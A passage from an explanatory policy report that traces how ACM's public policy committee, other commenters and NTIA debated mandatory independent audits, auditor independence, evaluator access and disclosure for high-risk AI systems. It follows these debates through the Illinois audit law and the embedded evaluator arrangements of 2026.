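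Two of the filings went to offices with broad responsibility for federal AI policy. On 7 July 2023, the committee sent comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had sought comments to help shape a national AI strategy. ACM's generative AI principles were already ten days old, so the committee could have cited them.

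The other filing went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 5 December 2023, the last day for comments. OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) concerned a draft memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. NTIA had also asked about government systems, but OMB, unlike NTIA, can instruct agencies. A commenter who persuaded OMB to require an independent evaluation could therefore affect what agencies had to do without a new law from Congress.

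## How other commenters and NTIA answered the same questions

Commenters from very different groups agreed that AI systems should be more open to scrutiny, according to NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024). They disagreed about whether that scrutiny should be mandatory. In its March 2024 report, NTIA sided with those who wanted mandatory independent audits of high-risk systems, though with reservations. A footnote in that report is the only evidence found so far of what USTPC told the agency.

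### The dispute over compulsory audits

Goodman, the report's principal author, described three camps. Many commenters insisted on mandatory accountability measures, others thought voluntary commitments would suffice, and many fell in between. Goodman did not count the commenters in each camp, and the footnotes give only examples, so the report does not show which camp was largest.

The US Chamber of Commerce, which favoured voluntary measures, put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said an audit requires technical and legal expertise, people who understand the setting in which the system operates, test data and computing power. The Certification Working Group, which favoured mandatory measures for the most capable systems, thought audits would cost little compared with developing a system. The Chamber and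 the working group can both be right, because a large developer could easily pay such a bill, but it might exceed what a small vendor earns from a hiring model in a year.

Opponents also argued that audits still lacked the standards they needed. TechNet, a technology trade association, called a mandate premature. The HR Policy Association, which represents heads of human resources at large companies, wrote that there were no mature, accepted standards for evaluating the bias and fairness of AI systems. Employers do have the four-fifths rule, but its weaknesses lend some support to the association's claim.

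The accounting firm PwC agreed that standards were missing but drew a different conclusion. It said readers learn little about the extent of an auditor's work or the auditor's qualifications when something is called an "audit" without reference to accepted standards. Even so, it wanted companies to disclose whether a third party had checked their system. PwC sells such checks, so it had a commercial interest in the answer, as did the companies that would have to pay for them.

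BSA, a trade association for software companies, was willing to accept a legal requirement for developers and deployers to carry out impact assessments, as long as the companies did the assessments themselves. It also opposed making companies publish the results, arguing that staff who expect outsiders to read an assessment will look less hard for problems. This is a serious argument against publication but a weaker one against audits, since an auditor can read an internal assessment without publishing it.

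Supporters of a mandate doubted that the market would produce honest audits. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that companies that choose their own auditors may avoid the rigorous ones and hire those who do more superficial work. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, said a certificate usually shows only that a developer followed guidelines that it or its industry wrote. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that companies would not conduct proper assessments and audits unless the rules affected what developers care about most. It considered voluntary measures insufficient and called for formal rulemaking, executive orders and new laws.

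Consumer Reports, which tests products, pointed out that the kind of audit researchers can do depends heavily on what information they can get. If a law required an audit but not access to that information, the auditor of the hiring model might only be able to test it from outside by submitting made-up applications.

Some of the harshest critics of voluntary commitments did not trust audits either. In a joint framework published in August 2023, two months after the comment deadline, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argued that regimes built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest companies and overburden small ones. They wanted companies to prove that their products were not harmful. The Future Society, a think tank, warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit mainly to escape blame later. Goodman had already coined a similar term,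 "audit-washing", with Julia Trehu in a 2023 law review article about weak audits that misrepresent a system.

### NTIA's case for requiring some of them

In the sixth of its eight recommendations, NTIA said federal agencies should use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems "as needed". It said evaluators should examine some systems both before release and regularly afterwards.

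Goodman wrote in the body of the report that audits are "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model", but conceded in the recommendations that it may not yet be feasible to require them for every such system. In answer to TechNet and the HR Policy Association, NTIA accepted that auditing was immature, but thought the requirements could start later and that the prospect of them would make auditing mature faster.

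NTIA's comparison with environmental and social reporting lends this some support. Assurance in that field became more standardised as investors and others demanded clarity and governments required or encouraged better reports. But NTIA also quoted a paper warning that certificates risk becoming "cheap talk" because it is unclear what the auditor is checking. A mandate creates demand for audits, and unless somebody also checks the auditors, cheap and lenient audits will meet that demand as well as good ones.

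Until standards exist, NTIA wanted auditors to disclose their methods and the criteria they use to call themselves independent. It noted that the main international standards bodies usually take about three years to produce a standard, and that buying the standards commenters had cited would cost more than $1,700. A group such as a nurses' union would have to pay that to check an auditor's work against those standards.

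NTIA also said that an auditor should at least be able to test the developer's claims about a system's performance, its fitness for purpose and the controls around it. If a developer claims that its hiring model satisfies the four-fifths rule, an auditor can get a fairly clear answer. But a developer could easily pass such an audit by claiming very little, so NTIA wanted auditors to apply substantive criteria whatever the developer had claimed. These might include the quality of the training data, and whether someone with enough authority who hadn't helped build or run the system had reviewed it.

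NTIA addressed cost in less detail. It said the costs "can be managed" and listed commenters' suggestions, such as sharing the work of developing standards, building on companies' internal assessments, and letting auditors put specific questions to a system without obtaining all the underlying data. It did not estimate how much these would save, so it left the Chamber's figure largely unanswered.

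NTIA did not draw up its own list of high-risk systems either. It thought risk was hard to judge apart from a particular use. It called OMB's draft categories for government systems a promising approach. Those categories presumed that certain uses affect rights or safety, but allowed exemptions. An agency that regulates hiring would still have to decide whether the hospital chain's model belonged in such a category.

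### Finding auditors and letting them in

ACM's committees left open who would be qualified to audit. NTIA favoured professional standards for auditors and thought a certification process might be justified. On auditors' independence, it cited the EU's Digital Services Act, under which independence depends partly on what other services the auditor sold to the company in the previous 12 months. Some commenters preferred the definition in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that tightened financial auditing after Enron's collapse. Others cautioned that an auditor can meet any formal definition and still be beholden to the paying client.

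Goodman acknowledged that with strict rules on independence and competence there may be too few auditors, and those few will be expensive, while looser rules will bring in more auditors but their audits may be worth less. NTIA proposed increasing the supply of auditors with federal money for training, research, prizes, test datasets and computing power. It also wanted the government to be able to evaluate systems itself, as a backstop. It did not decide who should pay for an ordinary audit, although Data & Society, a research institute, had suggested finding alternative funding to reduce conflicts of interest.

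NTIA agreed with Consumer Reports that evaluators often need to see inside a system. A researcher looking for discrimination may need only the inputs and outputs (for the hiring model, the applications and scores). Someone checking what a criminal could do with a stolen language model needs far more access. For such cases, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit then testing models for dangerous capabilities, cited the example of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

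Giving outsiders access also risks exposing trade secrets or personal data, and companies, much like the vendors Matthews described in 2019, may sue researchers for breaking their terms of service. Several commenters asked for a safe harbour, which would legally protect researchers who test systems in good faith. NTIA said only that the government should examine the idea thoroughly.

### Disclosure and liability

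NTIA found that developers already published a good deal about their models, but not in a form that allowed comparison. It looked at several model cards, which are short documents describing what a model is for and how well it performs. For its first LLaMA model, Meta listed the share of training data from each source, including the 4.5 percent from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, it said little more than that the data were a new mix from public sources. OpenAI declined to give details of GPT-4's size, architecture or training data. A reader cannot tell from such differences whether a company is hiding something or has nothing to report.

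NTIA recommended standard disclosures, perhaps including a label like the one on packaged food, with more detailed versions for experts and regulators. It noted that agencies could start on this without legislation. It also agreed that developers should keep documentation while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. Commenters had proposed three or seven years, and NTIA did not choose between them.

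NTIA thought disclosure leads to accountability only if someone acts on the information, for example by suing. A rejected applicant who never learned that a model had scored her would struggle to start a discrimination case. Better disclosures and audits would give her some of the evidence.

NTIA considered liability itself largely beyond the scope of its report. It expected courts, regulators and legislatures to work out who should be liable when a system causes harm, and proposed that the government convene legal experts and affected communities to advise on this.

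Commenters also disagreed about whether auditors should be liable. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, wanted auditors to be liable for false assurance. The Future Society argued that auditors should not bear all the liability because they lack the ability to detect novel risks, and preferred to divide it among developers, deployers and auditors. NTIA thought good auditing might depend on exposing some people, perhaps auditors, to liability and protecting others, perhaps researchers, from it.

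### The single citation of ACM's comment

NTIA cited the "Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Comment" once, in note 114, which refers to page 3. NTIA credited the comment to ACM as a whole, but it is almost certainly USTPC's filing, since the committee handles ACM's dealings with US government bodies.

Goodman cited the comment to support the point that the form of a disclosure should depend on its audience. According to the note, ACM thought documents such as model cards should "enable experts and trained members of the community to understand" models and evaluate their impacts. The same note cites the Chamber of Commerce, which wanted disclosures written for the average person, and Hugging Face, which had the prospective user in mind. The committee's emphasis on trained readers recalls the 2017 statement, which allowed organisations to restrict sensitive material to qualified people.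 The committee may have meant a broader group this time, since "trained members of the community" could include, for example, a union official who has taken a statistics course.

NTIA did not cite the comment when discussing audits, certification or liability. Most other mentions of "ACM" in the notes are references to papers from the association's conferences and journals, which are unrelated to the committee.

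NTIA endorsed three ideas that the committee had urged on NIST in 2022: tiers of risk, records good enough for an evaluator to use, and independent checks on the riskiest systems. These ideas were common in the docket, so NTIA's endorsement doesn't show that the committee influenced it. Goodman listed 20 comments in support of matching accountability to risk, and ACM's is not among them. One of the 20 came from the engineers' association IEEE, which used the committee's term "integrity level".

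NTIA cited only one remark from the committee's filing, but the rest may still have influenced the report. An NTIA employee read every comment, and Goodman described the report's list of what evaluations should cover as a synthesis of the subjects commenters mentioned most often. A comment could therefore have added weight to a popular idea without being cited.

### Independent auditing by the end of 2026

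Goodman had presented NTIA's recommendations as a natural follow-on to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. NTIA's report was not binding, so it did not need to be repealed, but the revocation ended the programme its recommendations were meant to extend.

Illinois has since enacted the kind of mandate that NTIA could only recommend. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but audits don't begin until 2028. NTIA had suggested a similar delay to give auditors time to prepare, though nothing indicates that Illinois got the idea from NTIA.

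At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know all the standards those auditors might apply. Opponents of a mandate complained about roughly the same situation in 2023.

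Two of the six had already given outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to resident bank examiners. ARC had proposed the same arrangement to NTIA three years earlier, and METR grew out of ARC's evaluation team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

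OpenAI's terms differ somewhat. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators can see much more than someone testing a public product, and their right to publish gives readers some protection against reports that hide problems. But unlike a bank, which cannot choose or refuse its examiners, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit these evaluators and helped set the terms.

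All of these arrangements are for the largest AI companies. None would cover the vendor of the hospital chain's hiring model, even though USTPC had named hiring among the uses that needed closer scrutiny.
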